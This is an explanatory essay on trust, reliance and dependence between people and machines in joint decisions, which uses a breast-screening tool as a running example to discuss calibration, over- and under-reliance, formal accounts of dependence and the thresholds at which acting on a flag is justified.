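# Trust between humans and machines in joint decisions

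## Who decides in a joint decision, and what trust and reliance mean

A joint decision is one to which at least one person and at least one machine contribute a judgement. Pilots make joint decisions with autopilots, plant operators with automatic controllers, and doctors with diagnostic software. In each case a person depends on a machine whose workings are only partly visible, and must decide how far to follow it. In breast screening, for example, a clinician reads X-ray images from women who have no symptoms. A screening tool, a program trained on earlier scans, scores each scan for how suspicious it looks and flags those with high scores. The clinician may follow or ignore a flag, and makes the final decision on whether a woman comes back for more tests.

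Suppose 1,000 women attend and ten of them have cancer. That rate is somewhat higher than in real screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.2 cancers per 1,000 among 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The imagined tool flags eight of the ten cancers and 99 of the 990 healthy women. The clinician therefore sees 107 flags, only eight of them on a cancer, while the two missed cancers are among the 893 unflagged scans.

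### Who has the last word

In the example, the tool advises and the clinician decides, but a hospital can divide the work differently with much the same software. *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* (2024) classifies such arrangements by who starts an action, who supports it, who makes the final decision, and when control passes from one party to the other.

Advice can come before or after the person makes a judgement. In an AI-first workflow, as *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) defines it, the person sees the recommendation and then accepts or rejects it. In a human-first workflow, the person makes a provisional judgement before seeing any recommendation. The German tool, Vara MG, combines the two. It tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the worklist before anyone reads them. For the most suspicious ones, it raises an alert only after the radiologist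 has called the examination unsuspicious. The alert marks the suspicious region and prompts a second look. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

A machine can also act unless a person vetoes it. An autopilot, for example, makes corrections without anyone's approval until the pilot takes the controls. Vara's "normal" tag comes close to this arrangement, although radiologists still read the tagged examinations. They spent a median of 16 seconds on each, against 30 seconds on examinations that the tool had left unclassified. Much of that gap may reflect easier images. Still, a hurried reader who only has to leave the tag alone is holding a veto more than making a fresh judgement. The human reading did catch some cancers. After it, 8,032 tagged examinations went to a consensus conference, where the readers and a head radiologist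 discuss doubtful cases, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer.

In their German study, Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged examinations, leaving the machine to decide those cases alone. With radiologists reading everything, the tool's group had a cancer detection rate 17.6 per cent above that of ordinary double reading. With the tagged examinations unread, the advantage would have been 16.7 per cent, and recalls would have fallen by 15 per cent. On 1 September 2026 Vara, the Berlin company that makes the tool, announced European certification for this mode, in which examinations that the system classifies as clearly normal need no radiologist. The company calls it a first for breast screening. Its co-founder Stefan Bunk is also the study's second author, so the evidence and the product are not independent. Other fields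 had autonomous systems earlier. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a system for diabetic eye disease that met its regulatory targets in a trial of 900 people with no specialist checking its output. People still decide the limits within which such a system may run, but they do so in advance, before the patients have been examined.

Some arrangements give the machine a vote or let it assign the work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial of each. In ScreenTrustCAD, the software served as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. A score above a preset threshold sent the examination to the consensus conference even when both radiologists had cleared it. In MASAI, the software first sorted the examinations by risk. Women at low or intermediate risk got one reader and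 women at high risk got two, and the readers also saw the software's advice.

Machines may also take their input from other machines. The 2024 survey lists this kind of arrangement as an emerging pattern called "supervisory orchestration", in which a person oversees several AI agents. In the clinic, one program might discard blurred images, a second flag the rest, and a third draft the report that the clinician signs. The clinician then judges the draft without seeing the first program's mistakes.

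We need to know who makes the decision before we can tell from a result whether the machine helps. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from September 2026, pooled three prospective trials. The ratio of cancers found with the machine to cancers found without it was 1.29 in MASAI, 1.04 in the ScreenTrustCAD comparison where software replaced one of two radiologists, and about 1.14 in AI-STREAM, a Korean study of single readers with software support. The reviewers reported a pooled ratio of 1.13 but advised against using it because the three trials addressed different questions.

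### From ironies of automation to trust in automation

Much of the early research came from control rooms and cockpits, where the usual arrangement was the veto, in which an automatic system ran the process and a human operator watched. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who think the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. The operator must also take over when something goes wrong. But skill fades without practice, so a formerly experienced operator may have become inexperienced just when the process needs more skill than usual.

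Watching the computer is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. And if the plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no clear standard for checking them. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. A clinician reviewing hundreds of scans tagged "normal" is in much the same position.

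Bainbridge mentioned trust only briefly in her paper, noting that making the computer fail more often might keep operators alert, but that they would then not trust it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, credit Thomas Sheridan with suggesting in 1975 that trust might govern dealings between people and automation as it does dealings between people. They cite Bonnie Muir's 1987 work for the idea of calibration, that a person's trust should correspond to what the machine can actually do. Lee and See conclude from later experiments by Muir and others that researchers can measure trust consistently, and that people tend to rely on automation they trust and to reject automation they do not.

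In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted what people do with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching an automatic system on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people miss its failures. Disuse is neglecting it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people around it, leaving them whatever role remains. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

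Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and blamed many of them on designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. The screening example has this fault. The tool flags one healthy woman in ten, but so many of the women screened are healthy that 99 of the 107 flags are false. A clinician who sees about twelve false flags for every true one may well start ignoring the flags.

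### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

By 2004, researchers had defined "trust" in many ways. The most widely accepted definition, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995, is a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Other writers used the word for the act of taking that risk. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose from a failure. Trust arises only where one party depends on another for something it wants, a relation that has its own formal account. The clinician trusts the tool if she expects it to flag the cancers and expects the unflagged scans to be healthy.

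*Reliance* is the observable act of following the machine's advice or leaving the task to it. The clinician relies on the tool when she recalls a woman because the tool flagged her scan, or passes a scan quickly because the tool didn't flag it.

Trust needs to be distinguished from reliance because workload, self-confidence and the effort of using a system also affect behaviour, and a definition that merges trust with behaviour would attribute their effects to trust. Lee and See borrow a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose the clinician hears that the tool missed a cancer last month (belief). She becomes wary of it (attitude) and decides to read the unflagged scans with extra care (intention). But with sixty scans left and half an hour to go, she doesn't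 take that extra care (behaviour). Someone who defined trust by behaviour would conclude that she trusts the tool completely, even though she is wary of it.

Trust and reliance therefore don't always go together. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may distrust an AI system and still have to use it, and this can happen to clinicians. In the German study, radiologists chose for each examination whether to open the viewer with AI support. But in a hospital that works as MASAI did, the software determines which scans get a second reader, so every clinician relies on it whatever she thinks of it. People may also trust an automatic system but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Bainbridge knew of a plant whose operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager stayed on site, though the manager's presence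 presumably did not improve their opinion of the automation.

### Matching trust to the machine

*Trustworthiness* is how well a machine does what others depend on it for, whatever its users believe about it. This can differ from how often the machine is right. The example tool is right about 899 of the 1,000 women (eight with cancer who were flagged and 891 healthy women who were not flagged). A tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 990 of them, but it would be worthless because clinicians depend on it to find cancer.

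Users often cannot judge a system's trustworthiness from the cases they see. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen those alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see the program's overall record.

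Trust is *calibrated* when its level matches the machine's trustworthiness for the task. If a tool catches about eight cancers in ten, a clinician who expects that rate has calibrated trust in its detection. She overtrusts it if she expects it to catch all ten, and distrusts it if she expects three. Lee and See add two other properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If a new X-ray machine reduced the tool's detection rate from eight in ten to five in ten and the clinician's trust barely changed, her trust would have poor resolution. Specificity (unrelated to the diagnostic measure of that name) is the degree to which trust is tied to particular functions or conditions. She might have good reason to trust the tool on most breasts but doubt it on dense ones, and a single overall level of trust wouldn't capture that difference.

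*Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. The clinician over-relies when she clears one of the two cancers the system missed because it has no flag. She under-relies when she dismisses one of the eight flags that mark a tumour. The terms come from misuse and disuse, but they apply to single pieces of advice, whereas the older research mostly studied whether people switched a system on or off. Under-reliance can be hard to observe. The German radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts they saw, and a woman who is not recalled has no biopsy to show whether the alert was right.

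A clinician with calibrated trust may still not know whether to accept the tool's advice on a particular scan. They may know that the tool misses two cancers in ten, but not which two. *Appropriate reliance* is a stricter standard. It means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because one can tell the difference. Raees and Papangelis emphasize this ability to tell the difference. A person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will get good results, but they are complying, and measures of reliance have to distinguish compliance from appropriate reliance.

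Clinicians can easily check advice that marks a spot on an image, because they can look at the spot. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided, though this hypothesis hasn't been directly tested. Confident wording may also convey more certainty than the answer deserves, which makes advice from language models harder to weigh than a flag on a scan.

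## Trust as dependence on another party

The clinician in the screening example has a reason to trust the tool only if she needs something from it. In *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) analyse this kind of need in terms that apply to both people and artificial agents, starting from what one party can do alone.

### Lacking a power that someone else has

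In this account, an agent has goals, beliefs, actions it can perform and resources it can use. A *task* is an action paired with the goal it should achieve. An agent has the *power* to do a task if its abilities and resources let it reach the goal in a particular context at a particular time. Power doesn't guarantee success, so each agent also has a degree of ability for the task, which is its probability of succeeding, from 0 to 1. An agent with the power has a degree of ability above a high threshold, and an agent without it has one below a lower threshold. Between the two thresholds, it is uncertain whether the agent has the power.

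Suppose a hospital sets these thresholds at 0.75 and 0.6. The example tool flags eight cancers in ten, so the hospital can treat it as having the power to flag cancers. If it flags only five in ten among women with dense breasts, it lacks that power for them, and they need some other arrangement.

One party *objectively depends* on another for a task when it lacks the power to do the task and the other has it:

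ObjDep(clinician, tool, task) = LoPow(clinician, task) and Pow(tool, task)

LoPow stands for lack of power. If the clinician must check 1,000 scans by Friday and has time to read only 600 with care, she lacks the power to check them all. The tool can score every scan by Monday evening. She depends on it even if she has never heard of it, because objective dependence holds whatever anyone believes. With another week, she could do the work alone. She might still depend on the tool in a looser sense, since Falcone and Castelfranchi also count cases where a party's own means are merely less convenient. Much everyday use of software probably involves this looser dependence.

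*Subjective dependence* is the belief that one depends on another party. The clinician must believe both that she can't do the task and that the tool can. These beliefs determine whether she turns to the tool, but it will help only if it can actually do the task.

A clinician who overrates her own eye, or underrates the tool, may not see that she depends on it. She may also believe she depends on the tool when she doesn't, either because it lacks the power she credits it with, as the Epic Sepsis Model did, or because she has that power herself without knowing it. For example, a radiologist may be sure she can't find tiny calcium deposits without the tool's marks, though her unaided record is just as good. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that she doesn't fully have this power, because an agent must believe it can do something before it decides to try. Her false belief may also become true.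 If she never reads unaided, her skill will fade, as Bainbridge warned, and she will come to need the tool.

Other parties can also create dependence on purpose. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe how one agent can make another dependent by depriving it of a skill or resource, or by persuading it that it lacks one. If a vendor's sales staff convince a clinic that its readers miss more than they actually do, they create subjective dependence without changing anyone's abilities.

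### Dependence in both directions, and on several parties

Dependence often runs both ways. In *reciprocal* dependence, two parties need each other for different goals. The clinician needs the tool's scores, and the vendor needs her verdicts and the biopsy results behind them to learn which flags were right. Each can trade with the other, but neither has a stake in the other's goal. The vendor gets its data whether or not the clinic finds cancers early. In *mutual* dependence, two parties need each other for the same goal, so a party that lets the other down also harms its own goal. Two radiologists who each read half of a day's scans are mutually dependent if both want no cancer in the whole batch to be missed. The clinician and the tool can also be described as mutually dependent, since the tool can't call a woman back for more tests and the clinician can't read every scan, although the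 tool has that goal only in the sense that its designers built it for the purpose. The vendor does have goals of its own, and its dependence on the clinic is mostly reciprocal.

A hospital's bargaining power over a vendor depends on who else is in the market. Falcone and Castelfranchi calculate bargaining potential from every party that could help and also needs something in return. For each one, they multiply the two sides' degrees of ability and divide by one plus the number of rivals asking that party for help, then add up the results. If a vendor has ability 0.8 at flagging and a hospital has ability 0.9 at supplying verified scans, the hospital's potential is 0.72 when it has no rivals. If three other hospitals also offer the vendor scans, it falls to 0.18. A second vendor in the same position would raise it to 0.36.

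A party may also depend on several others at once. In *OR-dependence*, any one of them is enough. The clinician who wants a second opinion on a doubtful scan can get it from the tool or from a colleague. In *AND-dependence*, she needs all of them, as with the three programs that filter images, flag them and draft her report. If each program works 95 times in 100 and their failures are independent, the whole chain works about 86 times in 100. OR-dependence can reduce failures. If the tool and the colleague each catch eight cancers in ten, and she consults both and acts on either, they would together miss only four cancers in 100 if their misses were independent. Their misses usually aren't independent, because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect.

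### What trust adds to dependence

Someone who believes they depend on the tool already believes that it can do the task, which is part of trusting it. But the tool may be able to do the task and still not do it. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) lists the beliefs involved in trust. The trusting party believes that the other party is competent and will do the task. It also believes that it needs the other party, or at least does better with it than without it, and that the goal will be reached as a result. When the other party has a mind, the trusting party also believes that the other party intends to do the task, will stick to that intention, and knows it can succeed.

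The two most important beliefs about the other party are that it is competent and that it is *willing*. A colleague can be willing in the ordinary sense, but a screening tool has no intentions, so the clinician instead needs to believe that it will run on her scans as she expects. That belief would be false if someone had switched the tool off or configured it for another purpose, even if its detection were excellent.

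Deciding to trust requires accepting a risk as well as holding these beliefs. Castelfranchi and Falcone treat this acceptance as a separate ingredient, because two people with the same beliefs may tolerate different amounts of danger. Their model includes a limit on acceptable damage. A clinician may refuse to let the tool clear scans alone, however small the chance of a miss, because she finds the harm of one missed tumour intolerable. A safer environment reduces the trust she needs in the tool itself. If a second reader also checks the scans, she can hand over work to a tool she wouldn't otherwise use.

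### Is trust just a probability?

Much of economics and game theory treats trust more simply, as a *subjective probability*, one's own estimate of how likely the other party is to do what one needs. In the passages that Castelfranchi and Falcone quote, the economist Oliver Williamson concludes from this that "reference to trust adds nothing" in commerce, where people calculate risks. He would keep the word for relations between family, friends and lovers.

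Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that if trust were only a probability, the word would be redundant and Williamson would be right to drop it. But they deny that it is only a probability, because an estimate rests on beliefs, and without those beliefs we can't explain why one piece of information changes it and another doesn't. They use one of Williamson's own examples, in which a girl is walking with a young man who may assault her. They say her father would ask his son what the young man is like, not how probable an assault is. A bare probability can't explain why the father would care about that and not about the colour of the man's car.

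Their second argument concerns what to do about a low estimate. In their model the degree of trust is a product:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × will do it

Each factor is the strength of a belief. Opportunity covers outside conditions, such as whether the scanner delivers usable images. Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful for a tool that reads dense breasts poorly and also gets its worst images from them. Still, multiplying them makes it easy to construct a test case.

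Suppose two screening tools each miss two cancers in ten, even though the images are always good. Tool A flags every tumour it can detect but can't detect the faintest ones, so its ability is 0.8 and its will-do factor is 1. Tool B can detect every tumour, but the hospital has configured it to stop flagging when the recall quota is full, so its ability is 1 and its will-do factor is 0.8. The product is 0.8 for both.

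For tool A, the hospital might improve its images, retrain the tool on faint tumours, or have a radiologist read scans of dense breasts extra carefully. None of this would help with tool B, which already detects the tumours it fails to flag. For tool B, the hospital has to remove the quota, or at least watch for days when the flags stop. A clinician who knows only the miss rate can't choose between these measures and may well spend money on the wrong one.

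A follower of Williamson could reply that the clinician only needs more probabilities. If the clinician knows each tool's chance of a miss given a faint tumour and given a full quota, the right precaution is obvious without any mention of "trust". This reply seems correct but incomplete, because someone had to think of asking about the quota, and a belief about why tool B fails suggested the question. The comparison of the two tools therefore works as an argument against using a single probability, but much less well against a detailed causal model with probabilities attached. Whether to call such a model "trust" is partly a choice of words, but the clinician needs to separate ability from willingness either way.

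### Situations that call for trust

Other researchers ask which situations require trust. In *Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust* (2011), Wagner and Ronald Arkin wanted a robot to be able to recognize these situations. They drew on interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology that describes an interaction by a table of what each party gets from each combination of actions.

One example is the trust fall, in which one person leans back and another catches her. Being caught is worth 6 to her, hitting the floor −6, and staying upright 0 whatever the other person does. The situation demands trust because her result depends on the other person only if she leans back, she prefers being caught to staying upright and staying upright to hitting the floor, and she must choose before she knows what the other person will do. Leaning back is an act of trust only if she also believes that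 a catch is likely enough.

A clinician who passes an unflagged scan after a glance is in much the same position. She has saved time if the tool was right, but done serious harm if it missed a cancer. Reading the scan in full protects her from the tool's mistake, assuming that she would spot the tumour. The case doesn't quite fit Wagner and Arkin's requirement that the trusted party not act first, because the tool scored the scan before she made her choice. But they need that rule to ensure that she can't be certain of the outcome, and she is still uncertain when the tool has acted first.

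Wagner and Arkin also mention *forced trust*, in which every available action leaves a person exposed to the other party. A clinician in a hospital where software decides which scans get a second reader has no option that avoids this exposure. By the test above, her situation doesn't demand trust, because the test requires a choice between trusting and not trusting.

Game theorists usually add the condition that the trusted party must stand to gain from betrayal. *Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021) lists this condition, *temptation*, among the standard requirements for trust. It fits machines badly, since a screening tool gains nothing by missing a tumour. Wagner and Arkin leave the trusted party's gains out of their account of trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone object to the condition even between people, arguing that being trusted can give someone a reason to perform well.

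Razin and Feigh show how to measure dependence. They imagine a person who can let an autonomous car drive or take the wheel. Letting it drive is worth 50 if the car works and −100 if it fails. Driving manually is worth −50 if the car would have worked, because she has an accident and regrets her choice, and 30 if the car is faulty. Averaged over the car's two behaviours, letting it drive is 15 points worse than taking the wheel. Averaged over her two choices, a working car is 35 points better than a failing one. The car's behaviour therefore affects her result more than twice as much as her own decision does. The numbers are invented, and the averages count a working car and a failing car equally, so they measure how exposed she is but don't measure how good the car is.

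Designers can also analyze interdependence before building a system. In Coactive Design, a method that Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues published in 2014, designers break a joint activity into small tasks and identify who could do each one and who could help. For the screening clinic, this would show that the clinician can catch the tool's misses only if she has time to look at unflagged scans.

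### A link with a condition and a result

The accounts so far treat trust as a mental state of the party that trusts, which is awkward when that party is a program. In *Trust as Dependence*, Singh (2011) offers a logic in which trust is a connection between two parties, like the connection a software architect draws between two components. The definition doesn't mention beliefs, although an agent that has beliefs may use them to form such a connection.

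Singh writes the connection as T, with the truster and trustee as subscripts and two propositions in brackets. The *antecedent* is the condition under which the truster expects something, and the *consequent* is what it expects. A customer who trusts a merchant to deliver if she pays has the link

T<sub>customer, merchant</sub>(pay, deliver)

For the screening tool, a link might be

T<sub>clinician, tool</sub>(scan uploaded by eight AND image readable, any visible cancer flagged by noon)

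The deadline belongs inside the proposition because Singh wants propositions to stay true once they become true. The link *activates* when its antecedent holds, which can happen in stages. Once the clinician has uploaded the scan, the only remaining condition is that the image is readable. When that holds too, the link is fully active and she expects the flag unconditionally. The link *completes* when the consequent comes true, and it then ceases to exist because she has nothing more to expect from it. If the antecedent holds but the consequent never does, the tool has broken the link, which Singh calls a betrayal of trust. If she never uploads the scan, the link is never exercised, and the tool has not broken it.

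When the tool doesn't flag a scan, the clinician may not know whether the woman is healthy or the tool has missed her cancer, and the difference may show only years later. Singh's logic can represent a link that is broken long before anyone notices, because it has an operator for what really happens, separate from what the parties know.

Now take the program that discards blurred images and the one that flags the rest:

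T<sub>flagging program, filter</sub>(image submitted, only a sharp image passed on)

The flagging program's programmers assumed that the filter would stop all blurred images, so they wrote no code to handle them. Singh says that trust in ordinary software is hard-coded in this way and is explicit only in the designers' minds. If a technician later loosens the filter to reduce repeat scans, the assumption no longer holds, and the flagging program scores blurred images as if they were sharp. If the designers recorded this dependence when they built the system, the technician could check it before changing the filter.

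The logic also has rules for combining links. Suppose the clinician trusts the filter to pass on a sharp image if she uploads a scan, and trusts the flagging program to flag any visible cancer if it gets a sharp image. Then she trusts the two together to do both if she uploads a scan. Singh's own example is a motor insurance claim, in which a driver depends in this way on an insurer, a claims consultant and a mechanic.

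Singh's links don't allow for degrees of trust, though he says a graded version would be valuable. His rules also don't determine whom to trust, just as the rules of probability don't determine what to believe. Formulas that turn a machine's record into a reputation address that question. Under one of his optional rules, whatever a fully active link leads one to expect will happen. That rule might work as a specification for a system, but it can't describe a tool that misses two cancers in ten.

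### Can people trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Singh's talk of betrayal would bother some philosophers. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier separated trusting someone from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. Had he slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, since he had never undertaken to be their clock. In Baier's view, trust involves depending on another's goodwill, and only trust leaves one open to betrayal. ("Reliance" here means counting on something, which is broader than the observable act of following advice.)

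By this standard, the clinician relies on the tool rather than trusts it. She may be upset when it misses a tumour, but the tool never had any goodwill toward her to withdraw. She could feel betrayed by a vendor that knew the tool missed tumours in dense breasts and kept quiet. Mark Ryan makes a similar argument in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He argues that because an AI system has no emotions and can't take responsibility, what people call trust in it is a form of reliance, and that calling it trustworthy draws attention away from the people who build and use it.

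Biccheri, Borgo and Ferrario, in *On the Relation of Instrumental Dependence*, collect several replies. Some writers accept a weaker sense of trust for artefacts. Others point out that people who use complex technology face the same uncertainty and vulnerability that make trust necessary between people. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of climbers, who trust their ropes in the sense that they stop questioning them. Hannibal and Weiss (2022), in *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, go further and apply interpersonal trust to robots by considering the robots' own vulnerabilities.

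Biccheri and colleagues argue from the structure of trust. Someone depends *instrumentally* on a person or an artefact when she can reach her goal only through an event in which that person or artefact takes part. Trust adds vulnerability, because she gives up some control over whether she reaches the goal, and she is more vulnerable the more the goal matters to her. All of this can hold for both a colleague and a screening tool. Biccheri and colleagues conclude that people can trust artefacts, and that "trustworthiness" means the same as the engineers' word *dependability*, which covers safety and confidentiality as well as continuous correct service. The weakness of their argument is that it mostly sets aside Baier's question about the difference between disappointment and betrayal. They grant that people form different emotional bonds with people and with objects, but don't discuss those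 differences.

Alon Jacovi and colleagues made a more practical proposal in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They define *contractual trust* as the belief that a system will keep to a particular contract, and a willingness to be vulnerable if it doesn't. The contract states what the system should do, for example "flag at least eight cancers in ten, in dense breasts as well as others". One can then say exactly what the system has violated without supposing that it has goodwill. The clinician may also trust the tool under one contract but not another, say on detection but not on patient privacy. The contract doesn't fully answer Baier or Ryan, because the tool never agreed to it, and any promise would have come from the vendor.

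Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system's ability to keep the contract would change the trust too. Suppose a clinician expects a tool to detect eight cancers in ten because she has read an audit of it, and a colleague expects the same because he liked the brochure. The figure is right, so both have calibrated trust. Only her trust is warranted, because if the tool got worse, the next audit would lower her trust, while his would stay the same because the brochure would not change.

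Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi (2022) build on this idea and connect it to monitoring. In the full sense of trust they focus on, the user relies on the system without checking it as she goes because she justifiably believes it is trustworthy. The clinician, for example, would pass unflagged scans without a second look because she has good evidence that the tool meets its contract.

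## When following a machine's advice is justified

An audit can give a clinician good reason to expect a tool to catch eight cancers in ten. When the tool flags a woman's scan, the clinician still has to decide what to do, based on how likely this woman is to have cancer and how bad each possible mistake would be.

### The threshold for acting on a flag

Call the probability of cancer, given the flag, *p*. Recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm and costs *F*. Sending home a woman with cancer is a miss and costs *M*. If the clinician recalls the woman, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If she doesn't, it is p × M. Recalling is the better choice when

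p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 per cent.

In the example clinic, eight of the 107 women flagged have cancer, so p is about 7.5 per cent. If a miss counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm, a flag alone doesn't justify a recall. Recalling all 107 women would do 117 units of harm, 99 from the false alarms and 18 from the two cancers the tool missed, while recalling nobody would do 90. Recalling on every flag is justified only if a miss is more than about 12.4 times as bad as a false alarm (99 divided by 8). Many people would put the ratio well above that. Aarti Singh, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that designers should build such systems around the consequences of different errors, and that missing a cancer is more serious than a false positive.

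A flag can also justify a careful second look instead of a recall. Suppose the second look carries a loss of 0.1 and always finds a tumour if there is one. If a miss carries a loss of 9, the second look is worthwhile whenever p, the probability of a tumour, is above about 1.1 per cent. Flagged scans are well above that threshold, while unflagged scans fall below it because only two in 893, or about 0.2 per cent, show a cancer.

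The value of p depends on the clinic as well as the tool. If five women in 1,000 had cancer instead of ten, the same tool would flag four of them and about 100 healthy women, and p would fall to about 4 per cent. A clinic can estimate p by calculating what share of its own flags turn out to be cancers. It can also use the tool's confidence score for each scan, provided that someone has checked the scores and corrected them if necessary.

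### Why the right average is not enough

Now suppose colleagues send the clinician doubtful scans for a yes-or-no opinion. Half of them show cancer, and she counts missed cancers and false alarms as equally bad, so she wants to be right as often as possible. Three quarters of the scans are ordinary and the rest are unusual, perhaps because of scars from earlier surgery. The tool is better than she is on the ordinary scans and worse on the unusual ones.

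| Percentage of answers that are right | Ordinary scans (75% of cases) | Unusual scans (25% of cases) | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the tool | 92 | 60 | 84 |
| Never follow the tool | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Follow it on ordinary scans only | 92 | 80 | 89 |

A clinician who expects the tool to be right 84 per cent of the time has calibrated trust in it, in Lee and See's sense, because that is its average accuracy. Her own average is 80 per cent, so she follows the tool on every scan. But she would be 20 points more accurate alone on the unusual scans, so following the tool on those lowers her overall accuracy by five points.

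She lacks functional *specificity*, because she trusts the tool equally on both kinds of scan. Lee and See also list temporal specificity, which she would need if the tool got better or worse over time.

She also needs enough *resolution*. The tool's accuracy differs by 32 points between the two kinds of scan. If she expects 85 per cent on ordinary scans and 81 on unusual ones, her average is still 84, but she expects a gap of only four points. She still thinks the tool is better than she is on unusual scans, so she follows it there and gains nothing from the distinction. If she expects 86 and 78, her resolution is still poor, but she now relies on her own judgement for unusual scans and reaches the full 89 per cent. Resolution improves her decisions only when it changes whether she follows the tool.

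This assumes that she can tell which scans are unusual. If she puts one scan in five in the wrong group, her accuracy falls from 89 to about 86 per cent. If she puts more than about 36 per cent in the wrong group, she would do better to follow the tool every time.

In practice, it is hard to tell when to believe the machine rather than people. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent. The researchers built rules to choose between the human and machine answers, mostly from how confident each was, but on average these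 did 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two throughout. Even that average overstates how well the rules did, because for each of the 260 set-ups it counts only the rule that turned out best on the test questions.

Confidence scores have the same problem as the clinician's single level of trust. A machine that gives every answer a confidence score of 84 per cent, and is right 84 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for picking out its mistakes. When Shi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from Sonnet, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Rescaling the scores can make them match the true success rate but mostly leaves their order unchanged, so it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

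People who misjudge when to trust a machine can do worse with its advice than the machine does alone. MIT Sloan describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. The researchers suggested that people who were worse at the task were also poor at deciding when to trust the algorithm. In a radiology study that one of its researchers described to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its advice didn't improve their accuracy on average. The advice helped when the AI was confident, especially that a case was negative, and made the radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain. They might have done better if they had seen only the confident advice.

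### What agreement is worth

Suppose the clinician thinks one of the doubtful scans shows cancer, and a second tool has flagged it too. Both she and the tool are right on 80 per cent of these scans. If their errors are independent, then out of 100 scans both are right on 64 and both are wrong on 4, so they are right on about 94 per cent of the 68 scans on which they agree. If they always make the same errors, they agree on all 100 scans and are right on 80, so the tool's agreement adds no evidence that she is right.

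Most pairs of judges make errors that are partly correlated. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between human and machine errors was 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors coincide. Between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, it was 0.60. If the same correlations held for two judges who were each right 80 per cent of the time, an answer that a person and a machine agreed on would be right about 87 per cent of the time, and an answer that two machines agreed on about 84 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because the tasks were very different from reading scans. They suggest that a second program may be a weaker check on a program than an equally accurate person is.

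When two equally good judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is as likely to be right as the other. The clinician will be right on 80 per cent of all the scans whichever one she follows. Their agreement makes her more confident in those cases but doesn't raise her overall accuracy. To become more accurate, she needs a better way to settle their disagreements. Using a third reader, equally good and independent of both, would raise her accuracy to about 90 per cent.

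In the screening clinic, where cancer is rare and missing a case does more harm than an unnecessary recall, agreement between the clinician and the tool can change the decision. Suppose the clinician, reading unaided, would also pick out eight cancers in ten and suspect one healthy woman in ten. If her errors are independent of the first tool's, about 39 per cent of the women whom both suspect have cancer, which is above the 10 per cent threshold. If she and the tool suspect exactly the same women, the figure stays at 7.5 per cent and a recall still isn't justified. The two accuracy records don't show how far the errors overlap, so she can't use them to tell which situation she is in.

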